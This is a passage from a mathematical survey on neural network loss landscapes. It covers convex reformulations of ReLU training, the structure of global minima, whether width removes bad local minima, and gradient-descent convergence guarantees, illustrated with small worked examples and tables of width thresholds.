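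Other exact convex formulations do not remove the difficulty either. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) gives one for networks of any depth, but the hard part is then deciding whether a matrix lies in a certain cone.

### Testing a network for optimality

The dual of the training problem is to find the best lower bound of the kind already derived for parallel networks with squared loss, that is, to maximise

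νᵀy − ½|ν|² subject to |νᵀ max(Xv, 0)| ≤ λ for every v with |v| ≤ 1.

Once the network has at least m* units, the maximum of this problem equals the minimum of the training problem, and the optimal ν is the residual R = y − Z of the optimal network, where Z is the vector of its outputs. The constraint is the polar condition, which is hard to check over all directions v at once. But Rᵀ max(Xv, 0) is linear in v within each cone, so convex optimisation can check the condition one cone at a time.

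For cone i, the check amounts to finding a list of non-negative numbers ζ, one per example, with

|Xᵀ(DᵢR + (2Dᵢ − I)ζ)| ≤ λ.

If the network has a unit in this cone with a positive outgoing weight, the vector inside the bars must equal λgᵢ/|gᵢ|, and ζ must be zero on every example for which Xgᵢ is non-zero. The conditions for hᵢ are the same, with −R in place of R. A network that satisfies all of these conditions is a global minimum, and when m ≥ m*, every global minimum satisfies them. Wang and colleagues turn these conditions into a test that takes polynomial time in N for data of fixed rank, although it still involves checking every cone.

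In the two-point problem, the optimal residual is (0.25, 0.25), and the dual value is 0.5 − 0.0625 = 0.4375, which matches the training objective. At the bad minimum, the residual is (0.25, 1). The direction v = −1 gives a product of 1, four times the limit, so the test fails. Capping the second entry at 0.25 gives a lower bound of 0.4375 on the optimal objective, so the objective at the bad minimum is at most 0.28125 above the optimum. Pilanci and Ergen suggest using the dual in this way to measure how far any trained network is from the optimum.

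### The set of all global minima

The convex program can have many optimal solutions, but they differ only in the lengths of the vectors gᵢ. Because the problem is convex, the average of two optimal solutions is also optimal. If the two solutions produced different outputs, their average would have a strictly lower squared loss, so all optimal solutions produce the same outputs Z*. If their vectors gᵢ pointed in different directions within the same cone, the average would have a smaller penalty, so the directions agree too.

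Mishkin and Pilanci (2023) used this in *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* to describe the optimal set exactly. Every solution has the form gᵢ = cᵢĝᵢ and hᵢ = eᵢĥᵢ, where ĝᵢ and ĥᵢ are the fixed directions. The solutions correspond to all non-negative cᵢ and eᵢ that make the total output Z* and are zero for any cone that no solution uses, so they form a polyhedron. The solution is unique if and only if the output vectors DᵢXĝᵢ and DᵢXĥᵢ of the cones in use are linearly independent.

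The corners of the polyhedron are the solutions whose units have linearly independent outputs, so no unit can be removed by rescaling the others. Mishkin and Pilanci give an algorithm that prunes any optimal network to a corner, using the same rescaling idea as Haeffele and Vidal's meta-algorithm. They also show that the optimal weights can jump as λ changes, even though the problem is convex.

According to Wang and colleagues, every global minimum of a network with at least m* units can be obtained from a solution of the convex program by reordering the units and splitting some of them. Splitting replaces a unit (v, u) with several copies (√γ v, √γ u) whose factors γ add up to 1. In one of their examples, the inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the targets are 1, 0 and 0, and λ = 0.1. The convex program has six patterns, but its solution has only one non-zero vector, (0.86, −0.79). Every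 global minimum of a network with five units therefore consists of scaled copies of one unit. Gradient descent found such a network in their trials.

### The widths at which the global minima connect

Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, showed that the directions in the polyhedron come from the dual optimum and studied how the set of global minima changes with width. Let M* be the largest number of units in an optimal network whose units have linearly independent outputs. A network with exactly m* units has only finitely many global minima. With m* + 1 units, splitting becomes possible, so some global minima join into continuous families. Some global minima are still isolated at width M*, but none are at width M* + 1. The set of global minima is connected at every width from min(m* + M*, N + 1) onwards.

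Their example has inputs −√3 and √3, both with target 1, λ = 0.1 and a penalised bias. The optimal output is 0.95 on both points. One unit can produce it using only its bias, which gives a constant function. Two units, each active on one of the points, can also produce it with the same total penalty. Both networks are optimal, but at x = 0 the first outputs 0.95 and the second 0.475.

| Width | Inputs ±1, no bias (m* = M* = 2) | Inputs ±√3, with bias (m* = 1, M* = 2) |
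|---|---|---|
| 1 | the convex optimum is out of reach | one global minimum |
| 2 | two isolated global minima | a curve of split constant units and two isolated global minima |
| 3 or more | one connected set | one connected set |

In the problem without a bias, the two global minima at width 2 differ only in which unit fits which example. Swapping the units' roles means moving both incoming weights through zero. When the first reaches zero, only one unit can produce output, so the objective must rise to at least 0.71875. At width 3, the spare unit can gradually replace either of the others by splitting its contribution. The global minima then form a closed loop of six arcs, and one can swap any two units without raising the objective.

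Kim and colleagues combine this connectedness with the path theorem for parallel networks to prove that if m ≥ N + 1, every point has a path to every global minimum along which the objective never increases. So for each level c, the weights with objective at most c form a single connected set. With several outputs per example, the threshold is N times the number of outputs, plus 1. Wang and colleagues had earlier ruled out bad valleys only for m ≥ N + 1 + m*. In the two-point problem, that threshold is 5, although 2 is enough.

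Kim and colleagues also attribute to Haeffele and Vidal the stronger claim that every local minimum is global once m ≥ N + 1. The two-point problem is a counterexample, since three units on the positive side form a bad local minimum. This counterexample does not affect the result about paths.

### Critical points as optima of smaller programs

Wang and colleagues also describe the points where training can stop, which are critical points in a generalised sense that allows for the kinks of the ReLU. At such a point, each unit has |v| = |u|, and any two units with the same pattern and the same sign of u point in the same direction. The network is also a global minimum of a smaller convex program that contains only the patterns that occur in the network. For this result, a pattern must also record the examples on which a unit's input is exactly zero.

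The bad minimum of the two-point problem is an example. All its units have the positive pattern, and the program with only that pattern minimises ½(g − 1)² + ½ + 0.25g over g ≥ 0. Its minimum is 0.71875, at g = 0.75. Training therefore found the global minimum of a convex program that lacks a pattern the optimal network needs. The objective at any critical point exceeds the global minimum by the difference between the optimal values of the program with only that point's patterns and the full program. Kim and colleagues add that the units at critical points can point in only finitely many directions.

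Mishkin and Pilanci also state the converse, that the optimum of every smaller program is a critical point of the network. This can fail when a solution lies on the boundary of its cone. For example, suppose the input (1, −2) has target 1, the input (0, 1) has target 0, λ = 0.25, and the program keeps only the pattern in which both examples are active. Its optimum is g = (0.75, 0), which puts the second example on the boundary. Making the second entry of g slightly negative would improve the fit to the first example, and the ReLU would keep the output on the second at 0. The cone constraint rules out this change, but the network has no such constraint, so its gradient at that point is not zero.

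### Sampling the patterns

Because K is so large, Pilanci and Ergen proposed drawing random Gaussian vectors v, recording their patterns and solving the program with only those patterns. The smaller program is still convex and its solution is a valid network, but its optimal value can be higher than the true minimum. On the two-point problem, two random draws give the same pattern half the time, and the optimal value is then 0.71875 instead of 0.4375.

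The loss disappears if the sample contains the patterns of some optimal network, but nobody knows those patterns in advance. Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, gave a guarantee that does not need them. They assume that the entries of X are independent standard Gaussians, that the ratio N/d is a constant c ≥ 1, and that d is large enough. If the number of sampled patterns is at least half of

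max(m*, 320(√c + 1)² log(N/δ)),

then with high probability the sampled optimum is at most C√(log 2N) times the true one, for some constant C. The resulting algorithm takes polynomial time in every dimension.

The proof first drops the cone constraints, so that a unit's pattern no longer depends on its weights, and bounds how much is lost by sampling in this easier problem. It then writes each resulting vector as a difference of two vectors inside the cone, and shows that this increases the total length of the vectors by a factor of at most order √(log 2N).

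The bound on the number of patterns grows slowly, but it is large even for small datasets. For N = d and δ = 0.01, its second term is 1,280 log(100N), which is about 13,200 for 300 examples and exceeds N until there are roughly 18,500 examples. In the paper's experiment with 300 examples and ten input dimensions, about 30 units were enough to bring the objective close to its best value, so the guarantee is much weaker than the observed behaviour. It also does not cover data with the strong correlations found in images or text.

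Kim and Pilanci derive a similar result for ordinary training. If a random subset of the initial patterns, fewer than half, changes during training and gradient descent converges to a critical point, then the objective at that point is also within a factor of C√(log 2N) of the minimum. Here the random initialisation serves as the sample. They checked the assumption for gradient descent on random data and on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits.

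Sampling is now the usual way to apply the method. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) extends the method to networks whose units send discrete pulses over time, and *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) uses a sampled program to train on human preferences.

### Three layers and convolutions

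The same approach works for some networks with two ReLU layers. Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers*, consider a sum of subnetworks

max(max(XW₁, 0)w₂, 0)·w₃,

where W₁ has m₁ columns, w₂ is a vector and w₃ is a number. A pattern now consists of the active examples for each of the m₁ units in the first layer and for the single unit in the second. With the patterns fixed, the subnetwork is linear in suitably rescaled weights, and the training problem again becomes a group lasso with linear constraints. At most N + 1 subnetworks are needed to reach its minimum.

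Ergen and Pilanci depart from ordinary weight decay by penalising only the squares of w₂ and w₃ and requiring W₁ to have norm at most 1. The output and the penalty then have the same degree in the penalised weights. They conjecture that weight decay may be the wrong penalty for deep ReLU networks, which is consistent with the bad minima it creates in networks with three or more weight matrices. They leave open the exact convex program for deeper subnetworks.

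The computational complexity is O(d³m₁³N^(3(m₁+1)r)), so the exponent of N now grows with the width as well as the rank. With rank-2 data and m₁ = 3, that exponent is 24. On all six small datasets, which had 16 to 120 examples, the convex approach reached a lower training objective than stochastic gradient descent, and it had a lower test error on five of them. For their larger image datasets, Ergen and Pilanci sampled the patterns.

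Convolutional networks apply the same small filter to many patches of an image, which reduces the number of activation patterns. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2020) shows that all the patches can be treated as inputs of dimension h, the filter size. With B patches per image, the factor (N/r)^(3r) in the running time becomes (NB/q)^(3q), where q ≤ h is the rank of the patches. For a fixed filter size, this is polynomial in the number and size of the images, even when the images have full rank.

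A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical. A 3×3 filter on 32×32 greyscale images gives h = 9 and 900 patches per image. For 1,000 images whose patches have full rank, the factor is (900,000/9)²⁷ = 10¹³⁵. The formula is only an upper bound, but it shows why exact solutions are limited to tiny problems.

### Sparse and Lipschitz-penalised networks

Limiting each unit to a few inputs greatly reduces the number of activation patterns. With 300 examples in general position in 100 dimensions, there are more than 10⁸¹ patterns. If each unit may use only two of the 100 inputs, there are 4,950 possible pairs of inputs with at most 600 patterns each, so at most about 3 million in total.

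Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025), in *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, use the convex reformulation to recover a hidden sparse network from its outputs. They fix the activation patterns in advance, which makes the model linear in the unknown weights, and then apply iterative hard thresholding. Each iteration takes a gradient step and then sets all but the largest weights to zero. Their theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, noiseless targets produced by a sparse network, and a list of all the patterns that sparse units can have. Each pattern must include at least a fixed fraction of the examples, and any two must differ on at least a fixed fraction. Under these conditions, the method converges to the hidden network's weights with high probability.

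The theorem needs a lot of data. If the hidden network has s non-zero weights, the algorithm must keep at least 32s weights, and the conditioning bound behind the theorem must hold for 65s. That bound is informative only if the number of examples, N, exceeds (65s)⁴, which is about 18 million even for s = 1. The experiments used 50,000 examples with sampled patterns, and the method usually found better sparse networks than iterative magnitude pruning, which trains a dense network and removes its smallest weights in stages.

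The argument behind the convex program can fail under a different penalty. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, penalise an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the output per unit change in the input. A small constant protects a network against small malicious changes to its inputs. With weight decay, one can merge two units that share a cone and a sign without raising the penalty, but merging them may raise the Lipschitz penalty. A convex program for the Lipschitz penalty must therefore allow several units with the same pattern.

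Yin and Lesage-Landry refine a trained network without seeking the global minimum. They fix its activation patterns, its outgoing weights and an auxiliary matrix from the Lipschitz bound, then solve the resulting convex program for the incoming weights. The trained network is one of the candidates, so the solution cannot be worse. Updating the matrix and repeating never raises the objective. In tests with 100 hidden units, this gave lower objectives than an existing method for the same penalty.

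They apply the same procedure to ordinary weight decay, starting from networks trained by gradient descent. If training has fully converged and no example lies exactly on the boundary of a unit's cone, Wang and colleagues' result implies that the procedure cannot improve the network, because the network already solves the program built from its own patterns. Any gain must come from training having stopped before convergence. Further improvement requires patterns that the trained network does not have, and finding them is the hard part of the problem.

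## Does making a network wide enough remove its bad minima?

Enough width removes bad valleys, but in general it does not remove bad local minima. From 1995 to 2019 the literature contained a theorem stating that it removes both, and a short argument comes close to proving this false claim. Unless noted, the results below are for training without weight decay.

### The rank argument

Let T be the matrix of the last hidden layer's outputs, with one row for each of the N training examples and one column per unit. Let V be the output weights and Y the targets. The network's outputs are TV, and the gradient of the squared loss ½‖TV − Y‖² with respect to V is Tᵀ(TV − Y). As in the rank test for deep linear networks, if T has rank N, any point where this gradient is zero has TV = Y, a perfect fit, whatever the other weights are. For any other differentiable convex loss, such a point is a global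 minimum by the same reasoning.

Rank N requires at least N units, or N − 1 if the output has a bias, which acts as an extra column of ones. The approximate version of the linear test also applies here. The loss is at most g²/(2s²), where s is the smallest of the N singular values of T and g is the norm of the gradient in V. Many proofs that gradient descent converges in very wide networks rely on showing that s stays away from zero.

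For distinct inputs and common smooth activations, T has rank N for almost all weights. For example, with inputs 1 and −1, activation eᵗ, and two units with incoming weights a and b, the determinant of T is e^(a−b) − e^(b−a), which is zero only when a = b. In general, such determinants are analytic functions of the weights, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero.

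But the critical points usually form a set of measure zero too, so all the bad ones could lie where the rank drops. In the example, suppose the targets are 1 and −1. The point with a = b = 0 and both output weights zero is critical, and its loss is 1. It is a saddle, because setting a = t, b = −t and the output weights to t and −t moves both outputs towards their targets. To prove that a wide network has no bad local minima, one would have to show that every bad critical point where the rank drops is a saddle.

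### A wide layer inside a deep network

Yu and Chen's 1995 theorem stated that a network with one hidden layer of at least N sigmoid units has no bad local minima. *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Hein, 2017) extended the approach to deep networks, where the wide layer k can be any hidden layer. The activation must be analytic and strictly increasing, like the sigmoid, tanh or softplus (log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth version of the ReLU).

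Let Fₖ be the outputs of layer k on all the examples, and let Δⱼ be the derivatives of the loss with respect to the inputs to the units in layer j.

1. The gradient in the weights entering layer k + 1 is FₖᵀΔₖ₊₁. If Fₖ, together with a column of ones for the biases, has rank N, a zero gradient forces Δₖ₊₁ = 0.
2. Backpropagation computes Δₖ₊₁ by multiplying Δₖ₊₂ by the weights between the two layers and then by the slopes of the activation. The slopes are positive, so they cannot produce the zeros. If the weights have rank equal to the width of layer k + 2, they cannot either, and Δₖ₊₂ = 0.
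3. Repeating step 2 up to the output shows that the loss has zero gradient in the outputs.

The extra rank condition in step 2 applies to every weight matrix above layer k + 1. It can hold only if the widths never increase from layer k + 1 on, which gives the network a pyramid shape.

Nguyen and Hein then replace the condition on Fₖ with a condition on the Hessian with respect to the weights entering layer k + 1, possibly together with those of some later layers. If this Hessian is invertible, then after any tiny change to the lower weights, a tiny change to these upper weights makes their gradient zero again. Some tiny change to the lower weights gives Fₖ rank N, and the resulting point is a global minimum by the three steps. Since this point can be arbitrarily close to the original, the original is a global minimum too.

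Nguyen and Hein state this theorem for any width of at least N − 1, but the Hessian condition can hold only at width N − 1. If layer k has N units or more, Fₖ with its column of ones has more columns than rows. The weights entering a unit of layer k + 1 can then move in some direction without changing that unit's input on any example. The loss is flat in that direction, so the Hessian is not invertible. For wider layers, only the three-step argument remains, and it covers critical points where Fₖ has rank N. Nguyen and Hein acknowledge that they cannot exclude bad minima at degenerate points or where the upper weights have low rank, although they conjectured that the low-rank ones do not exist.

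In 2016, Daniel Soudry and Yair Carmon instead used the gradient with respect to the hidden weights. In a leaky ReLU network, whose units have a small positive slope instead of zero when inactive, the output is linear in these weights as long as no unit switches between active and inactive. With d inputs and m hidden units, there are dm hidden weights. Soudry and Carmon showed that if dm ≥ N, the training error is zero at every local minimum where the loss is differentiable, for almost every dataset. This takes far fewer than N hidden units when d is large, but the result requires random noise on the slopes, similar to dropout.

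### A bad local minimum at every width

Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, proved that Yu and Chen's theorem is false. A version of their counterexample needs only three examples. Let the inputs be −1, 0 and 1 with targets 0, 3 and 0, and let the network be a sum of m softplus units,

f(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ log(1 + e^(wⱼx + bⱼ)).

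If every wⱼ and bⱼ is zero and every uⱼ is 1/(m log 2), the output is 1 on all three examples, and the loss is ½(1 + 4 + 1) = 3.

This point is a local minimum for every m. Small changes keep every uⱼ positive, and since softplus is convex, a sum of positive multiples of softplus units is a convex function of x. Its outputs therefore satisfy f(−1) − 2f(0) + f(1) ≥ 0. The closest such outputs to (0, 3, 0) are (1, 1, 1), so no small change can bring the loss below 3. But three units can fit the data exactly if two have w = 1 and w = −1, each with an output weight of about −12.5, and the third adds a constant of about 20.3.

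At the bad minimum all the columns of T are equal, so its rank is 1. An arbitrarily small change, such as moving two of the wⱼ to 0.01 and −0.01, raises the rank to 3, and some choice of output weights then fits the data perfectly. But in this example the output weights for those two wⱼ must be about −120,000, because the columns of T are still almost identical. So hidden weights arbitrarily close to the bad minimum allow a perfect fit, but only with output weights far from their values at the minimum.

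The general construction also puts the units of a layer in the same state. To second order, small changes to the weights can then change the outputs only by combinations of a constant, the input coordinates, and products of two coordinates. Ding and colleagues choose the targets so that no such change lowers the loss. Their theorem covers networks of any depth and width whose last hidden layer has at least two units, with any activation that has non-zero value, slope and curvature at some point. It requires N ≥ 3 and N > d²/2 + 3d/2, and holds for almost all inputs.

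The theorem has two restrictions. First, the targets must be special. The softplus example requires the best straight-line fit to the targets to be horizontal, which is true of almost no targets. Ding and colleagues removed this restriction for sigmoid networks with one input and one output, showing that bad local minima exist for a set of targets of positive measure if the width is at least N and N > 5. Second, the number of examples N must exceed a bound that grows with the square of the input dimension d. For 32×32 colour images, d = 3,072, so the theorem applies only with more than 4.7 million examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training.

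A companion theorem covers activations that are linear on some interval, such as ReLU and leaky ReLU. If every hidden layer is wider than the input, the network has a local minimum with positive loss for almost all datasets with N > d + 1, and this minimum is bad whenever the network can fit the data. For two examples and one input, however, Ding and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer of two or more units has no bad local minima if the activation is analytic, never has zero slope, and is non-zero at zero. They first conjectured that this would hold for larger datasets too, but found the counterexample when their proof failed for three examples.

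### What width does guarantee

In the softplus example, a path along which the loss never increases leads from the bad minimum to a perfect fit, so the minimum is not the bottom of a bad valley. Because the units are identical, shifting all the output weight onto the third unit leaves the output unchanged. The first two units then have zero output weight, so their incoming weights can move to w = 1 and w = −1 without changing the output. T now has rank 3, which makes a perfect fit possible. The loss is convex in the output weights, so it decreases all the way from 3 to 0 as they move in a straight line to that fit.

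Venturi and colleagues prove that such a path exists from every starting point for a network with one hidden layer of width at least N, any continuous activation and any convex loss. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) introduces a similar proposition by saying that such networks have no bad local minima, but the proposition rules out only bad valleys.

The required width depends on N because a single unit's outputs on N examples form a vector with N entries, so the vectors from all possible units span at most N dimensions. Venturi and colleagues show that a width equal to the dimension of this span is enough to rule out bad valleys. If the loss is an average over a continuous distribution of inputs instead of N examples, the dimension is infinite unless the activation is a polynomial. For ReLU, softplus and sigmoid units, the same paper proves that at every width,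 some data distribution gives a loss with arbitrarily bad valleys.

However, these valleys tend to lie at low loss. For positively homogeneous activations and random hidden weights, Venturi and colleagues show that once the width is of order (1/λ) log(1/(λδ)), with probability 1 − δ there is a path along which the squared loss never increases and ends within λ of its best possible value. This width does not depend on N.

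*On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2018) proves a weaker property for deep networks under very mild conditions. If the last hidden layer has at least N units, the activations are continuous and the loss is convex, there is no bad basin. A bad basin is a closed and bounded set of weights that contains no global minimum and has strictly lower loss than all nearby points outside it. The paper first proves this for smooth activations that give T rank N after a tiny change to the weights, then approximates every other continuous activation by these and shows that the property survives in the limit. The threshold is sharp because with N − 1 units, some one-hidden-layer networks and targets have a bad strict local minimum.

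This theorem adds little for ReLU networks without weight decay. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the output unchanged, so sets of equal loss are unbounded and no bounded basin can exist at any width.

*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) also rules out valleys that stretch to infinity. For leaky ReLU networks, one layer with at least N units is enough if the widths strictly decrease after it. As in the softplus example, the proof first frees redundant units without changing the loss, then adjusts their biases until the wide layer's outputs have rank N. Above that layer, the leaky ReLU can be inverted, and so can full-rank weight matrices with decreasing widths. Changing only the weights directly above the wide layer can therefore move the network's outputs anywhere.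 The ReLU cannot be inverted, and Nguyen's result for it requires every hidden layer to have at least N units.

He proves that when the first hidden layer has 2N units, the weights with loss at most c form a connected set for every c. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) lowers 2N to N + 1. Kim and colleagues later found the same threshold for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and weight decay.

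He also shows that N units can be too few to keep the global minima connected. If the N target vectors are linearly independent, the square matrix T must be invertible at a perfect fit TV = Y. Swapping two units gives another perfect fit but changes the sign of T's determinant. Any path between the two passes through a matrix with determinant zero, where the fit cannot be perfect, so the global minima are disconnected. This counterexample requires at least N outputs, so it does not show that a network with one output needs N + 1 units.

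The N units can be in different layers. In *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (2018), Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein connect hidden units from different layers directly to the output. N such units are enough to rule out bad valleys, because the rank argument applies to all of them together.

### Quadratic and polynomial activations

With the activation t², the required width can depend on the input dimension d instead of N. A network with one output computes

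f(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ(wᵢ·x)² = xᵀSx, where S = Σᵢ uᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ.

The output is linear in the symmetric d×d matrix S, so the loss is convex in S. A network with d units can produce every such matrix.

In the first case, all the output weights are fixed at 1 and only the wᵢ are trained, with at least d units. At a local minimum, Gwᵢ = 0 for every i, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to S.

- If the wᵢ span the input space, then G = 0, and the point is a global minimum.
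- If they do not, they are linearly dependent, so Σaᵢwᵢ = 0 for some numbers aᵢ that are not all zero. Adding taᵢv to each wᵢ, for any vector v, changes S by a positive multiple of t²vvᵀ. Since the loss cannot fall, vᵀGv ≥ 0 for every v. By convexity, no other network with positive output weights can then have a lower loss.

So there are no bad local minima, but the network can produce only matrices S without negative eigenvalues. If at least d of the fixed output weights are positive and at least d are negative, the argument applies to each group separately, so vᵀGv is both at least 0 and at most 0 for every v, and G = 0. This explains the width of 2d in a theorem of Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee, which Venturi and colleagues cite for fixed output weights. Venturi and colleagues also cite Du and Lee, who need a width of only √(2N) for squared loss.

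When the output weights are trained too, bad local minima exist at every width. Suppose all the targets are positive, every wᵢ is zero and every uᵢ is negative. After any small change, the outputs are still at most zero, so the loss cannot fall. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) gives this example for all even powers, so Du and Lee's result can hold only for fixed output weights.

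Arjevani and colleagues also show that gradient flow reaches such minima from a set of starting points with positive measure. For the activation t², each quantity uᵢ² − ½|wᵢ|² stays constant during training. A single unit with one input x = 1, target 1, u = −1 and w = 1 starts with u² − ½w² = ½. Since u² can never fall below ½, u stays negative. The weights converge to u ≈ −0.71 and w = 0, and the loss falls from 2 to ½.

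In a wider network, this trap requires every unit to start with uᵢ < 0 and uᵢ² > ½|wᵢ|². With one input and standard Gaussian starting weights, the probability that this happens is about 30% for one unit and about 7 in a million for ten.

Arjevani and colleagues prove that a quadratic network with at least d units has no bad valleys for any smooth convex loss, so its bad minima have paths out of them. With fewer units, some convex loss does create bad valleys. For d = 10, the general bound of Venturi and colleagues requires 55 units and their improved bound for squared loss requires 21, while Arjevani and colleagues' bound requires 10. At these widths, any critical point whose matrix S has rank d is a global minimum, so checking the rank is a simple way to certify one.

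Less is known about higher powers. With two inputs and the activation t⁵, three units are enough to give every point that is not a global minimum a non-increasing path to a lower loss. But with three or four units, some convex losses still have bad valleys, where the loss keeps falling but does not approach its global minimum as the weights go to infinity. With six units, these valleys do not occur.

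### The thresholds compared

The last column of the table gives the width for N = 50,000 examples with d = 3,072 inputs, the size of CIFAR-10.

| Result | Network | Width needed | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soudry and Carmon | one hidden layer, leaky ReLU, noisy slopes | N/d | differentiable local minima are global | 17 |
| Nguyen and Hein | deep, smooth increasing activation | N − 1 in one layer | critical points that meet the rank and Hessian conditions are global | 49,999 |
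| Venturi and colleagues | one hidden layer, any continuous activation | N | no bad valleys | 50,000 |
| Li and colleagues | deep, any continuous activation | N in the last hidden layer | no bad basins | 50,000 |
| Nguyen, 2019 | deep, leaky ReLU | N in one layer, then decreasing | no bad valleys | 50,000 |
| Nguyen, 2019 | deep, ReLU | N in every hidden layer | no bad valleys | 50,000 per layer |
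| Nguyen, 2021 | deep, leaky ReLU | N + 1 in the first layer, then decreasing | connected sets at every loss level | 50,001 |
| Soltanolkotabi and colleagues | quadratic, fixed output weights | 2d | no bad local minima | 6,144 |
| Du and Lee | quadratic, fixed output weights | √(2N) | no bad local minima | 317 |
| Arjevani and colleagues | quadratic, all weights trained | d | no bad valleys | 3,072 |

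Weight decay can raise the width at which bad minima become rare far above the number of training examples, N. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) divides the weight space of a ReLU network with one hidden layer into regions in which every unit keeps its activation pattern. The width must reach about four times the sum of C(N − 1, i) over i from 0 to d − 1, where d is the number of inputs, before most regions contain a global minimum and few contain a bad local minimum. For 300 examples with three inputs, that is about 179,000 units, whereas 301 are enough for paths along which the loss never increases. The threshold should be much lower when a small network generated the targets without noise.

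Widening can also fail to remove bad minima when a "student" network learns to imitate a fixed "teacher". *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) proves, with a proof checked in Lean, that for one ReLU teacher with three units and two inputs, a student of any width from three upwards has a bad local minimum. This minimum is strict at width three and flat at larger widths. However, a bad minimum can exist without training often reaching it. In the experiments of *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026), ReLU students as wide as their teacher often stopped at one of a few distinct loss levels above zero. With a teacher of 17 units, adding two units to the student brought most final losses close to zero.

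## When does gradient descent provably reach a global minimum?

A landscape theorem describes the whole loss surface, but gradient descent uses only the slope at its current point. A ReLU network can have, from every starting point, a path to a global minimum along which the loss never increases, and still train to a bad local minimum, as in the two-point example when all the units start on the positive side. Even without bad local minima, the weights can diverge to infinity or take extremely long to leave a saddle. A proof that gradient descent reaches a global minimum has to follow the weights from a stated starting point and show that the loss keeps falling until it reaches its minimum. Existing proofs do this by showing that the weights stay close to where they started, by bounding the loss in terms of the size of its gradient, or by letting the number of hidden units go to infinity.

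### Very wide networks near their starting point

Let f be a network with one output. Let e be the vector of its N errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, and let the loss be ½|e|². Let J be the matrix whose i-th row contains the derivatives of f(xᵢ) with respect to all the weights.

1. Under gradient flow, the weights move with velocity −Jᵀe.
2. The outputs change at J times that velocity, so e changes at the rate −Ke, where K = JJᵀ. This N×N matrix is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry (i, j) is the inner product of the weight gradients of f(xᵢ) and f(xⱼ).
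3. The squared error |e|² therefore changes at the rate −2eᵀKe. If every eigenvalue of K is at least κ > 0, this rate is at most −2κ|e|².
4. If that remains true throughout training, |e|² at time t is at most e^(−2κt) times its starting value, and the training error goes to zero exponentially.

K depends on the weights, so its smallest eigenvalue could drop as they move. But while the eigenvalue bound holds, |e| falls by at least √κ for each unit of distance the weights travel, so they travel at most |e(0)|/√κ, where e(0) is the starting error. The bound therefore only needs to hold within that distance of the start, and it does when the network is wide enough.

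In a wide network, a tiny relative change in the weights is enough to fit the data, and it leaves the kernel almost constant. We can see this in a network of m linear units with one training example, whose input and target are both 1. The output is f = (1/√m)Σuⱼvⱼ, and the kernel K is a single number, the average of uⱼ² + vⱼ². Under gradient flow, K² − 4f²/m stays constant. If f starts at 0 and K at 2, then K ends at √(4 + 4/m) when f reaches 1. That is 2.83 for one unit, 2.01 for a hundred and 2.0001 for ten thousand. The weight vector moves at most 0.71 at any width, while its starting length is √(2m), or 141 for ten thousand units.

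The first proofs for nonlinear networks required very wide layers. In 2018 Simon Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches zero loss on a ReLU network with one hidden layer if its width is of order N⁶/κ⁴, where N is the number of training examples and κ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinitely wide network's kernel. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues covered deep ReLU networks in the same year, with a width polynomial in N, the depth and the inverse of the distance between training inputs. Difan Zou and Quanquan Gu gave the exponent of N in that width as 24, and reduced it to 8 in 2019. Quynh Nguyen's 2021 proof required only one wide layer, with width of order N, N² or N³ depending on the initialisation.

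| Result | Layers that must be wide | Growth with N | Size for N = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | the only hidden layer | N⁶ | 10²⁸ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | every hidden layer | N²⁴ | 10¹¹³ |
| Zou and Gu | every hidden layer | N⁸ | 10³⁸ |
| Nguyen | one hidden layer | N to N³ | 10⁵ to 10¹⁴ |

The last column ignores constants and the factors for depth, κ and the distance between inputs. Nguyen's proof is shorter because it does not track the whole kernel. If T contains the last hidden layer's outputs, the output weights contribute TTᵀ to K, and the other layers can only raise the smallest eigenvalue. The proof therefore only has to show that the smallest singular value of T stays above zero during training. This extends the rank condition for wide layers to a guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum.

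These guarantees are limited because a network whose weights barely move behaves like a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of f at initialization, so it does not learn new features from the data. The learning rate in these proofs is also usually inversely proportional to the width, and hence very small for wide networks (Wang, 2026, *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*).

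Whether a wide network trains this way depends on the size of its initial weights. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) considers initial weights of variance w^(−γ) in networks of width w. As w grows, a network with γ < 1 starts very close to a global minimum and far from every saddle, while one with γ > 1 starts close to a saddle and far from every global minimum. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) describes the same change from the kernel regime to "active" regimes as the initial weights shrink.

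### When the gradient bounds the loss

Step 3 is a special case of a condition named after Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality requires that for some μ > 0,

|∇F|² ≥ μ(F − F*),

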